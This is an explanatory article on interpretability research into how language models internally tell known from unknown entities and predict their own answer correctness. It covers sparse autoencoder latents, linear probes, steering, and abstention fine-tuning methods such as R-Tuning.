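# Internal signals of knowledge in language models and their reuse by abstention fine-tuning

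## Background: what happens inside a model before it answers, and how it is taught to abstain

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one short piece at a time. Suppose a user asks it which sport Michael Jordan plays, and then which sport Michael Batkin plays. Jordan is a famous basketball player, and Batkin is a made-up athlete. A base model, which has only been pre-trained, will tend to name a sport for both, because pre-training always rewards a guess at the next word. A tuned model, which is the same network after further training as an assistant, may answer "basketball" to the first question and decline the second. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language summary of research on its Claude models, uses these two names and reports that Claude answers the question about Jordan and declines the one about Batkin.

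A model abstains when it declines to answer because it does not know the answer, for instance by writing "I don't know". Abstention differs from safety refusal, in which a model declines a harmful request that it may be able to fulfil. Developers teach models to abstain through abstention fine-tuning, which is further training on examples in which the model answers what it knows and abstains on what it does not.

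It is less clear what this training does inside the model. To treat Jordan and Batkin differently, a tuned model's internal activity must differ between the two names. Fine-tuning may create that difference. Alternatively, the base model may already separate the names, even while it guesses a sport for both, and fine-tuning may only connect that separation to the words "I don't know". The model may also learn surface cues from its training examples, such as odd spellings or a certain style of question. A connection to a general signal of missing knowledge should carry over from athletes to films or chemistry, whereas a learned cue should fail on questions that lack it.

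### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For example, the name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea becomes the four tokens Piet, ro, Men and nea (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, 2023). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers.

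Each layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several units, called heads, and lets a token take in information from the tokens before it. The other part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Both add to it:

xₗ = xₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

Here xₗ is a token's vector after layer l, aₗ is what attention adds and mₗ is what the MLP adds. The running total is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and writes to it, so a later layer can use an earlier layer's results only through this stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which has around 50,000 tokens in the older models GPT-2 and GPT-J. The whole question passes through every layer (48 in the GPT-2 version that Geva and colleagues studied) before the first word of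 an answer appears, and researchers can record the residual stream at any token after any layer.

### How a model recalls a fact

How a model tells a known athlete from an unknown one is presumably related to how it retrieves facts. In the prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of", Obama is the subject, the birthplace is the relation, and "Honolulu" is the attribute that the model has to supply. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2025) describes three steps in successful retrieval. Early layers add many facts about Obama to the vector at the subject's last token. Attention in the middle layers carries this information to the last token of the prompt. Upper layers then extract the one attribute that fits the relation.

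The evidence for these steps comes mostly from Geva and colleagues, who disabled parts of GPT-2 and GPT-J and measured the effects. When they blocked the last token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the correct answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words of the prompt lowered it by 35 to 45%. This effect occurred at earlier layers, which suggests that the relation reaches the last token before the subject does. They also translated the subject's vector into vocabulary items. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2, these included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". Late in the network, nearly half of the top 50 items were related to the subject. Cancelling the early MLP layers reduced that share by about 88%, while cancelling attention reduced it by less than 30%.

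The extraction step selects the answer from the many items encoded in the subject's vector. In 68% of queries, the model's final answer was the top item in at least one attention update at the last token, yet that answer ranked only about thousandth, on average, in the subject's vector. Geva and colleagues therefore attribute most of the extraction to attention heads in the upper layers, although MLPs also do some.

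In 2023, Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied a narrower case, how the base model Pythia 2.8B retrieves the sports of 1,500 athletes. The first two layers combine the parts of the name at its last token, the next few MLP layers look up the athlete, and later attention heads extract the sport. The lookup barely depended on context. When the team gave the model the name alone, they could still read the sport from the activations with only a small loss of accuracy. If a model looks up a name as soon as it appears, a failed lookup could leave a trace at the name's last token, well before any answer begins.

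That last step is an inference. Geva and colleagues kept only queries that the model answered correctly, and the DeepMind team kept only athletes for whom the model gave the right sport more than 50% probability, so neither study describes what happens with Michael Batkin. The details also vary between models. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a similar circuit in Google's Gemma 2 models, but *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) locates factual associations more in attention than in MLPs for models based on Qwen, a Chinese model family. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes recall as several mechanisms whose contributions add up, so any single three-step path is a simplification.

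### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

Most methods for studying these activations assume that a property such as "this is a basketball player" corresponds to a direction, a vector in activation space along which the property varies. This assumption often works, but Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list counterexamples, including the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. They argue that claiming a property corresponds to a direction makes sense only for a stated model, layer, property and dataset. The choice of property made a large difference in one of their cases, in which researchers trained a small model on Othello moves and then tried to read the board from its activations. The researchers got 62 to 75% accuracy when they classified pieces as black or white, but 99% when they classified them as belonging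 to the player about to move or to the opponent.

The tool in that experiment was a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes an activation vector x, computes a weighted sum w·x + b and predicts the property from the result. In Pythia 2.8B, for example, a linear probe at the last token of an athlete's name recovered the sport with about 90% accuracy by layer 6. (The Google DeepMind team derived that probe's weights from one of the model's own attention heads, but more often researchers train a probe on labelled examples.)

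Accuracy can be a misleading measure of a probe. If a model gets nine questions in ten wrong, a classifier that always predicts "wrong" is 90% accurate but useless. Researchers therefore often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random question the model will answer correctly than to a random question it will get wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. AUROC still depends heavily on which errors are included in the test. On a Llama model, Cheang and colleagues report roughly 0.86 to 0.93 for detecting one kind of false answer and 0.48 to 0.69 for another.

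A probe finds only what a researcher has decided to look for. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, starts without labels. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

Each dictionary item, or latent, has a fixed direction d and an activation value a, which is zero for nearly all latents on any given input. Training balances the reconstruction error against the number of active latents. Researchers then have to work out what each latent responds to. For example, one latent in Claude 3 Sonnet is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Some latents in Gemma 2 distinguish names that the model can recall facts about from names that it cannot.

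Steering changes the activations while the model runs. The researcher picks a direction d and a strength α and replaces the activation x with x + αd. For example, adding the Golden Gate Bridge direction makes Claude 3 Sonnet start writing about the bridge. The reverse operation, ablation, subtracts a direction's contribution to show what the model does without it.

### Information that is present and information that is used

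A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it, because the probe is a separate classifier and may have found information that no later layer uses. The probe may not even have detected the property it is named for. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out that a probe can score well by memorising which words go with which label. Researchers check for this with control tasks, in which they give words random labels and see whether the probe learns those just as easily.

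Only an intervention can establish that a model uses a direction in its activations. If the model relies on the direction, removing or adding it should change the output, but often the output stays the same. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether models encode which broader category a concept belongs to. Probes could read this from all four models, but in one of them, Qwen3 14B, the directions that carried the information only weakly influenced the words the model predicted.

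In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a single probe that reads truth from the activations of the tuned model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They instructed the model to respond deceptively to factual statements with "True" or "False". Using an SAE with 16,384 latents, they ranked the latents by how closely they align with the probe's direction and, separately, by how sensitive the model's output is to them. Only about 12% of the top latents appeared in both rankings. Ablating these shared latents flipped the model's output on 13 to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Ablating latents that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and ablating random ones flipped 1%. The gap shrank to 12% against 9% when the researchers ranked latents on one half of the data and tested on the other, so the contrast is real but smaller than in the first results.

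In a sample of 800 statements, removing shared latents changed the model's answer from "True" to "False" 86 times and from "False" to "True" only 4 times. The intervention pushed the model towards one word and did not make it more truthful. An intervention can therefore prove that a direction affects the output without showing what the direction represents. A large enough intervention can also disrupt a model in ways that have little to do with its normal operation, so careful studies compare against random directions and check that the output still makes sense.

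The same distinction applies to abstention. A probe that separates Jordan from Batkin in a base model shows that a signal was available for fine-tuning to reuse. To show that fine-tuning did reuse it, researchers have to intervene on that same signal in the tuned model and see abstention change.

### The recipe for abstention fine-tuning

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) introduced the standard form of abstention fine-tuning in *R-Tuning*, where they call abstention "refusal". They argued that ordinary instruction tuning trains a model to guess because it supplies an answer to every training question, including questions whose answers the model never learned.

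Their remedy starts by having the base model answer all the training questions and comparing its answers with the correct ones. The researchers put the questions it gets right into a "certain" set and those it gets wrong into an "uncertain" set, then retrain the model on both. In the main version, every example keeps its correct answer, followed by "I am sure" or "I am unsure" according to the set. In a second version, a phrase such as "It is not known" replaces the answer to each uncertain question. This version is closer to what users of chat models see. When asked what field Lee Alvin DuBridge worked in, a conventionally tuned model answered "Music" (the right answer is physics), while the model that had learned to abstain replied that it did not know.

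The sorting is crude, since a lucky guess counts as knowledge. In a variant that doesn't need correct answers, the model is asked each question ten times, and the half of the questions with the most scattered answers are labeled uncertain. Both methods' labels depend on the model being trained. The same question can be "certain" for a large model and "uncertain" for a small one, so the question's text doesn't fully determine the label. To predict the label well, the model has to use its own internal state, or features of questions that happen to correlate with its errors.

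Zhang and colleagues tested the result on subjects that the training data had left out. They trained on half of the subject areas in ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, and in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and kept the other half for testing. These are the results of the second version for LLaMA-13B, the largest model in the study:

| Test questions | Share answered | Tuned model's accuracy on those | Base model's accuracy on those | Base model's accuracy on all questions |
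|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, trained subjects | 44% | 87% | 79% | 42% |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 30% | 76% | 69% | 34% |
| MMLU, trained subjects | 43% | 57% | 56% | 41% |
| MMLU, new subjects | 48% | 67% | 63% | 48% |

On new ParaRel subjects, the base model answered about a third of all questions correctly, but about two thirds of those the tuned model chose to answer (last two columns). Abstention therefore tracked what the base model could already do, even on subjects where the tuned model had seen no examples of when to abstain.

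Zhang and colleagues concluded from results like these that abstention is a "meta-skill" that carries over from one task to another. Their other evidence is mixed. They trained the main version on a mixture of five datasets and tested it on a sixth, using average precision, which is higher when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. The largest model scored 80.4, compared with 75.7 under conventional fine-tuning, but the two smaller ones gained less than two points. On new ParaRel subjects, the middle-sized model scored 74.6, lower than the 78.1 it reached with conventional fine-tuning.

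The 13-billion-parameter model abstained on 98% of questions about things that do not exist, such as the lifespan of an animal called the Leogoteo. The rate was 2% after conventional fine-tuning and 5% for the base model. But all the questions in that test were unanswerable, so a model that abstained on everything would have scored 100%.

It is unclear why training on ordinary factual questions also affects questions about a Leogoteo. Zhang and colleagues hypothesize in passing that learning to predict uncertainty writes information about confidence into the model's hidden states, which would make the signal at least partly a product of fine-tuning. Ferrando and colleagues instead suggest that chat fine-tuning repurposed a mechanism the base model already had. If the base model already had a general signal of missing knowledge, the transfer would be easy to explain, because training would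 only have to connect that signal to the output once. But a model that had only learned to abstain on strange-looking words like "Leogoteo" would score just as well.

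## Recognising an entity: latents that separate known from unknown names

If a base model already separates names it can recall facts about from names it cannot, the difference should be visible at the name's last token, where the model looks up those facts. Ferrando and colleagues searched for this difference there in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used publicly available SAEs trained on the base models, so whatever the SAEs' latents represent was learned in pre-training, before any developer had taught the models to abstain.

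### Sorting names by what a model can recall

The search needed a large supply of names with known facts attached. The researchers took them from Wikidata, a public database of structured facts:

| Entity type | Number of entities | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball players | 7,487 | Birthplace, birth date, teams |
| Films | 10,895 | Director, screenwriter, release date, genre, duration, cast |
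| Cities | 7,904 | Country, population, elevation, coordinates |
| Songs | 8,448 | Artist, album, publication year, genre |

For each attribute, the model completed a sentence such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", and a program that tolerates small spelling differences compared the completion with the database. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. The researchers discarded entities with exactly one right answer. The labels therefore depend on the model, as they do in R-Tuning.

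The unknown entities in this dataset are real, including Leo Barnhorst, a player whose birthplace the tuned Gemma 2 2B gives as Berlin. Made-up athletes like Michael Batkin were not used to select the latents, which is a strength of the design. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), which borrows the method to make models forget chosen information, instead uses synthetic names such as "Jaime Vasquez" as its unknown set. Latents selected that way might respond to a quirk of how the names were generated.

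### Choosing the latents

An SAE latent is zero on most inputs, so the researchers could simply count how often each one was active. Let f_known be the share of known entities on which a latent is active at the name's last token, and f_unknown the share of unknown entities. The latent then has two separation scores:

s_known = f_known − f_unknown

s_unknown = f_unknown − f_known

A latent with an s_unknown of 1 is active on every unknown entity and on no known one. A score of 0 means the latent is active on the same fraction of entities in both groups.

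A latent could reach a high overall score by responding to, say, obscure athletes and nothing else. To find general latents, Ferrando and colleagues computed the score separately for each entity type, kept the lowest of the four, and chose the latent whose lowest score was highest. This is the max-min rule. The following example uses invented firing rates for two candidate "unknown" latents:

| Entity type | Latent A active on unknown / known | Score of A | Latent B active on unknown / known | Score of B |
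|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 95% / 5% | 0.90 | 70% / 10% | 0.60 |
| Films | 85% / 5% | 0.80 | 65% / 10% | 0.55 |
| Cities | 30% / 10% | 0.20 | 60% / 15% | 0.45 |
| Songs | 80% / 10% | 0.70 | 70% / 15% | 0.55 |

Latent A has the better average (0.65 against 0.54), but it hardly distinguishes known cities from unknown ones. The max-min rule therefore picks latent B, whose worst score is 0.45. The real search covered all latents in all layers, except those active on more than 2% of random tokens from a large text collection, because a latent that common is unlikely to be specific to names. The researchers selected latents using half of the entities and kept 40% for testing.

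In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the best separation scores for all four entity types rise through the early layers, peak around layer 9 and then level off. The best worst-case score also rises towards the middle of the network, which suggests that latents in early layers mostly work for one entity type, while latents that work for all types appear later. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B show a similar pattern.

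The two latents selected in Gemma 2 2B are in layers somewhat past the peak. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026), an audit of the same pair, identifies the known-entity latent as number 7957 in layer 13 and the unknown-entity latent as number 11898 in layer 15.

The known-entity latent is active on LeBron James, San Francisco, *12 Angry Men* and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". The unknown-entity latent is active on a player called Wilson Brown, a city called Anthon, a film called *20 Angry Men*, a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine", and Michael Joordan. The altered titles are the most informative examples. *12 Angry Men* and *20 Angry Men* end in the same word, so any difference in activations at that word must come from the words before it. Both titles also use common words, so a latent that merely responded to rare words would be unlikely to distinguish them. However, the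 researchers picked these few examples, and larger samples provide better evidence.

### New songs and predictable words

A model cannot have stored facts about a song that came out after its training data ended. Ferrando and colleagues collected 283 song titles released after the models' knowledge cutoff and measured how often the two selected latents were active on them:

| Share of new songs on which the latent is active | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
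|---|---|---|---|
| Known-entity latent | 6% | 22% | 13% |
| Unknown-entity latent | 53% | 55% | 76% |

The difference is in the expected direction in every model, and the test doesn't rely on the models' own answers to label the songs. But in Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity latent was inactive on nearly half of the songs, and neither latent was active on at least 41% of them. Song titles are difficult because many are ordinary phrases or repeat the title of an older song, and the researchers acknowledge that some may have appeared in the training data. Even so, a system that abstained only when this one latent was active would fail to abstain on many unfamiliar titles.

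In all three models, the latents' activations on general web text barely correlated with the probability that the model had given to each token (correlations of 0.00 to 0.07). The researchers tested this because the words in a famous name are easier to predict than those in an obscure one ("Jordan" is a likely word after "Michael"), so the latents might have reflected how predictable the current token was, with no connection to stored facts.

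This result is weaker than it looks, because the known-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B is active on only 0.6% of tokens, and a latent that rare can hardly correlate strongly with anything that varies across all tokens. If the latent were a simple on-off switch, its correlation of 0.067 would mean that predictability differs by almost 0.9 standard deviations between the tokens where it is on and the rest. The unknown-entity latent in the same model has zero correlation with predictability, so predictability explains that latent much less well. However, the researchers note that tokens on which the unknown-entity latents are active tend to be somewhat less predictable than average.

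### What the latents do to recall

A base model has not been fine-tuned to abstain, which raises the question of whether the latents have any function in it. They might affect the extraction step of recall. In Gemma 2 2B, the attention heads that carry out this step include L18H5 (head 5 in layer 18) and L20H3. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, L20H3 promotes the words "NBA", "basketball" and "Clippers", and for the song "Boombastic" it promotes "reggae" and "Jamaican". Both heads attend more to known entities than to unknown ones.

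The latents could cause this difference because of how attention works. The last token of the prompt produces a vector called a query, q, and each earlier token produces a key, k. The larger the product q·k, the more the head takes from that earlier token. The key is computed from the residual stream x at the name by a matrix W, so k = Wx, if one ignores a normalisation step. Adding a latent's direction d with strength α changes the score as follows:

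q·W(x + αd) = q·Wx + α(q·Wd)

Adding the direction makes the head attend less to the name if q·Wd is negative and more if it is positive.

Ferrando and colleagues tested this by steering at the name's last token. When they added the unknown-entity direction to prompts about known entities, the extraction heads paid less attention to the name. When they added the known-entity direction to prompts about unknown entities, attention rose. They then compared the average effect over later heads with that of ten random SAE latents, using 100 prompts. The known-entity latent raised attention significantly more than the random latents in ten out of ten comparisons for both Gemma models and in seven out of ten for Llama. The unknown-entity latent lowered it significantly more in nine out of ten for Gemma 2 2B and ten out of ten for Llama, but in only one out of ten for Gemma 2 9B. (In that model, the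 second-best unknown-entity latent succeeded in nine out of ten.)

The researchers added the directions at a moderate strength, 100 in the Gemma models. When they later steered the tuned Gemma 2 2B towards abstaining, they used 400 to 550, about twice the length of the residual vector itself. A strength of 100 is therefore less likely to have simply broken the model. However, adding a direction shows only that the latents can change attention. Measuring how much of the natural gap in attention they cause would also require removing the unknown-entity direction from names that already carry it and checking whether attention recovers.

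If the latents do work this way in normal operation, the signal is useful before any fine-tuning. A base model must predict the next word even when it doesn't recognise a name such as Wilson Brown, and copying attributes from a failed lookup would only add noise. Its predictions would be better if they relied on the rest of the sentence instead. This would explain why pre-training, which never rewards "I don't know", might still produce a signal that abstention fine-tuning could reuse.

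The same latents have a much weaker effect when the prompt asks about knowledge directly. The researchers asked "Are you sure you know the movie…? Answer yes or no", changing the entity type as needed, and measured the score for "Yes" minus the score for "No". "Yes" scored higher even for unknown entities. Steering known entities with the unknown-entity latent reduced the difference, and steering unknown entities with the known-entity latent increased it slightly. So a model can have a fairly good internal signal that a name is unfamiliar and still answer that it knows the name.

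### Obscure, invented and misspelled names

Famous and obscure names differ in many ways, and harder comparisons are needed to find out which of the differences a model's activations reflect. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, compared famous, obscure and invented Polish names, with 42 of each in four domains: athletes, cities, writers and musicians. The models were four sizes of Bielik, a family of Polish language models, all of them instruction-tuned. Instead of SAE latents, Brzezinka used linear probes, which read the activations at the end of the question, several tokens after the name. For athletes, the probes achieved these results:

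| Comparison | AUROC across the four models |
|---|---|
| Famous and invented | 0.99–1.00 |
| Famous and obscure but real | 1.00 |
| Obscure but real and invented | 0.82–0.91 |

The second row compares two groups of real people, so the signal does not depend on fake names. The scores in the third row are higher than expected. The models should know about equally little about a lower-league player and an invented one, so a signal of familiarity alone would score close to 0.5. Part of the excess comes from reporting the best layer for each model, since even randomly shuffled labels sometimes reach 0.74 on samples of this size. The rest must reflect either the form of the names or a slight familiarity with the real ones.

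Spelling alone can help distinguish real names from invented ones. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, repeated the comparison with 1,200 real and 240 invented Polish entities. A simple classifier that saw only short letter sequences separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.79, while probes on the activations of four larger models scored between 0.86 and 0.93. The activations therefore contain information beyond spelling, but a test that relies on invented names will overstate how much of a model's signal reflects knowledge.

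Misspelled names raise a different problem, because the facts may still be in the model. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) looked for "entity cells", single MLP neurons that are consistently active on one entity, whatever the sentence says about it. In the base model Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the cells for 200 popular entities were in the first six layers. Reversing and amplifying the activation of Barack Obama's cell reduced the model's recall of facts about him to 12% of normal and left recall about Donald Trump nearly untouched. The cell stayed the same under most misspellings and rephrasings of Obama's name, so a misspelling can still reach the neuron that recall depends on.

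It is unclear how this fits with Gemma's unknown-entity latent being active on the name Michael Joordan. The extra letter may break the lookup in Gemma 2 2B, in which case the latent correctly marks the name as unknown. Or the model may still be able to complete "Michael Joordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", and the latent is responding to the odd spelling. Checking both the completion and the latent on a few hundred misspelled names would show which explanation is right. So far, the two findings come from different models and a handful of names.

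Names that contain a famous word could cause the opposite error. In Yona and colleagues' published list of entity cells, Helen of Troy shares a cell with Troy, Atlético de Madrid with Madrid, and the Empire of Japan with Japan. The method reads activations at the last token, so these cells may respond more to a familiar final word than to the whole name. An invented club or empire whose name ends in a famous word might then trigger the wrong lookup. "Turquoise Submarine" suggests that latents in the middle layers can correct for this, since by then the last token carries more information from the tokens before it.

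### Other languages

Ferrando and colleagues used only English examples, and most of the evidence from other languages is about probes. Brzezinka kept the Polish names and changed only the question around them, from "Kim jest…?" to "Who is…?". Probes trained on one version retained 96 to 101% of their AUROC on the other. When the test names were also new to the probe, the Bielik models retained 98 to 100%, but two Gemma 4 models retained only 74 to 93%. Even the better result is limited, because the name, which matters most, was identical in both languages.

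Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, translated whole questions from English into seven other languages. Their probes detected false premises, such as the one in "When did Google release ChatGPT?". In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe trained on English questions had an accuracy of 89% in English and 79% in Khmer, even at the layer where probes transferred best. Probes trained on Khmer lost less accuracy when applied to other languages. These results suggest that some signal of a faulty question is shared between languages. However, Google and ChatGPT are both familiar names, so this signal can't be entity recognition. Xiao, Chan and colleagues also tested questions about non-existent entities, which are closer to the case of Michael Batkin, in five languages and found a similar structure.

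A small exploratory experiment used a model closer to the original study's, Gemma 2 2B. It tested five pairs of English prompts and three pairs of Arabic ones, each pair with a known and an invented entity. Copying internal features that were active only for Michael Jordan into the English prompt about Michael Batkin at double strength raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5%. In Arabic, the probability of the word for "ball" rose at normal strength but fell sharply at double strength. The thousands of copied features would include any related to Jordan, including those for basketball, so the experiment provides little evidence about recognition itself. With only three Arabic pairs, it is best treated as a reason to run a proper test.

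### Familiarity and stored facts

Ferrando and colleagues describe their latents as detecting whether the model can recall facts about an entity. The latents might instead detect whether the model has seen the name often. These two explanations are hard to separate with their dataset because a model usually learns most about the names it sees most. The best test cases would be familiar names about which the model can recall very little, but many of these were probably discarded because the model got exactly one answer right.

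The labels are also noisy, as the researchers acknowledge. A model may guess an attribute without knowing the entity, or know the entity but none of the attributes in the database. The chance that guessing produces a wrong label depends on how many attributes there are. If, for illustration, a model guessed each attribute of an unknown entity correctly 10% of the time, it would get at least two right for about 3% of unknown players, who have three attributes, and about 11% of unknown films, which have six.

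Random errors of this kind make the two groups more alike and lower the separation scores, so the true separation may be better than reported. Systematic errors are a bigger problem. A model can often infer a city's country from the look of its name, or a film's genre from its title, so a latent might partly track how informative a name is. The max-min rule helps somewhat, because a latent that depended on such clues for cities would have to work equally well for basketball players.

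The Polish experiments show more clearly that a model can recognise a name without reliably recalling facts about the person. In the smallest Bielik model, with 1.5 billion parameters, a probe separates famous from invented athletes almost perfectly. Yet when Brzezinka sampled five answers about each of the 42 famous athletes, this model got all five right for none of them. The larger models did so for 2, 10 and 19 athletes. The grading was strict and counted answers cut off by the length limit as wrong. Under a more lenient standard the numbers were 6, 16, 24 and 33, so recall still rose steeply with model size, while the recognition signal was already close to its maximum in the smallest model. The small models did have some stored facts about these people. A typical error was to identify the footballer Robert Lewandowski correctly but credit him with a world championship he never won.

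Qwen3-14B is a more extreme case. A probe on its activations separates real Polish entities from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.86, but only 16% of the model's answers were correct even for the 10% of entities with the most Wikipedia views. In the Polish-adapted models, the familiarity score also rises with an entity's page views (rank correlations of 0.28 to 0.57), while in Gemma 4 and Qwen3 it barely does (0.11 at most). The correlation was 0.19 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.36 in a model made by training it further on Polish text. This pattern would be expected if the signal reflected how much text about an entity the model had seen.

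However, Brzezinka trained these probes to tell popular entities from invented ones, which ties the score to popularity by design. The score still reflects more than popularity, because in Bielik-11B and Qwen3-14B it helped predict wrong answers even after Brzezinka controlled for page views and entity type. Nobody has yet tested the SAE latents in Gemma 2 on names that are familiar but poorly remembered, so it is uncertain whether they behave like these probes. It seems safer to me to say that these latents detect familiarity, which stored facts usually accompany.

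The signal is also limited by its position. In "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", the title comes before the relation, so at the title's last token the model has no information about whether the sentence will go on to the director or the running time. A latent active at that token can reflect how well the model knows the film in general, but not whether it knows the particular fact the sentence will require. A tuned model that relied on this signal alone would abstain on questions about Michael Batkin but attempt any question about Michael Jordan, including one about the name of his first schoolteacher.

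## Knowing the answer: probes that predict correctness before the model responds

A model can recognise the name Albert Einstein without being able to give his shoe size. A signal at the last token of the name cannot show whether the model can answer a particular question about him, so researchers also record activations at the last token of the question, or just after it, and test whether they predict if the model will answer correctly. Activations that do are an answer-correctness signal.

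For abstention, such a signal would be more useful than entity recognition, because a tuned model could use it to give Einstein's year of birth and abstain on his shoe size. It is also harder to establish, because some questions are difficult for every model, and a probe may learn to detect them without detecting anything about this particular model's knowledge. A high AUROC is therefore convincing only if it exceeds that of a predictor given only the text of the question.

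### From the entity to the question

In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) tested whether a model's activations on an entity's name predict how accurately it answers questions about that entity. They gave six models sentences such as "This document describes Napoleon" and averaged the activations at the name's last token over three layers, about three quarters of the way through the network. Their probe, KEEN, takes this average, z, and computes σ(θ·z), where θ is a learned vector and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. They trained the probe on 3,472 entities, with about five questions each, to predict the share of an entity's questions that the model answers correctly.

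On entities the probe had not seen, its predictions correlated with the model's actual accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68, compared with 0.25 to 0.32 for the number of views of the entity's Wikipedia page. If the model's activations reflected only how often it had seen a name, and not stored facts, page views should have predicted accuracy nearly as well, although they are a rough measure of what was in the training text. Five of the six models were base models, so the signal in the activations doesn't depend on chat fine-tuning.

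In a further experiment, Gottesman and Geva fine-tuned LLaMA2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about one entity at a time. Accuracy on that entity rose by 0.16 on average and its KEEN score by 0.18. Accuracy on other entities fell, but their scores hardly changed. For 85 of these entities, average accuracy dropped from 0.50 to 0.24 while the average score went from 0.46 to 0.49. Copying each entity's activations from a middle layer into the second-to-last layer restored accuracy to within 0.01 of its original level. The activations still contained the facts, but the later layers of the fine-tuned model no longer carried them through to the output. Fine-tuning can change a model's answers while leaving an earlier signal in place, as the reuse account requires. However, the experiment did not involve abstention, and it also shows that such a signal can overestimate the tuned model's accuracy.

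KEEN gives one number per entity. It can estimate that a model will answer 55% of questions about Napoleon correctly, but not whether the model can name the military academy he attended.

Predictions for single questions go back to Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They had Anthropic's models answer each question in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the target for that question was a probability of two thirds. They then added an extra output to the model and trained it to predict this number, which they called P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. These are the AUROCs for the largest model, with 52 billion parameters:

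| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| LAMBADA (supplying a passage's last word) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K (school maths word problems) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training only on trivia generalized very well to arithmetic but poorly to most other tasks. The predictions also depended on the text around a question. The model gave a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and 78% when the researchers put the relevant Wikipedia article before the question.

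Kadavath and colleagues trained the whole model along with the new output. They showed that a model can learn to predict its own success, but the training may have created the signal the model relied on. To find out whether the signal was already there, researchers have to leave the model unchanged and train only a probe.

### A correctness direction learned from trivia

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, did this for six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the activation h at the last token of each question, let the model answer, and marked the answer right or wrong. Their probe is about as simple as a probe can be. It takes the average activation for questions the model answered correctly and subtracts the average for those it got wrong:

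w = μ_correct − μ_wrong

A new question's score is its position along this direction, measured from the midpoint μ between the two averages:

score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖

For each model, they chose the best layer using 10,000 TriviaQA questions and computed the direction from other TriviaQA questions. They applied it unchanged to five kinds of question: which country a city is in, the year a notable person was born, which country won an Olympic event, simple arithmetic, and math word problems from GSM8K. All answers were free-form, which makes lucky guesses rare.

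There were two baselines. One was a classifier trained on the same TriviaQA results that saw only an embedding of the question, a vector that a separate OpenAI model computes from the text. The other was the confidence, from 0 to 100%, that the model stated when asked. Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model, had these AUROCs:

| Test questions | Correctness direction | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
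|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.826 | 0.759 | 0.580 |
| Notable People | 0.708 | 0.583 | 0.594 |
| Cities | 0.880 | 0.672 | 0.694 |
| Medals | 0.770 | 0.568 | 0.665 |
| Arithmetic | 0.835 | 0.449 | 0.913 |
| GSM8K | 0.499 | 0.573 | 0.598 |

The first row makes the direction look better than it is relative to text classifiers. A stronger text classifier, made of decision trees, reached 0.853 on TriviaQA for this model and beat the direction on TriviaQA in all six models. So on questions like those in training, the text predicts a model's errors better than this direction in its activations does.

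The direction's advantage appears on new kinds of question. On Cities it beat the better baseline in every model, by 0.07 to 0.22, and on Notable People by 0.06 to 0.12. The text classifier had probably learned which trivia topics tend to cause errors, which helps little with questions about cities. On Medals, the direction led by 0.1 only in Llama 3.3 70B, and the text classifier beat it in Qwen 2.5 7B.

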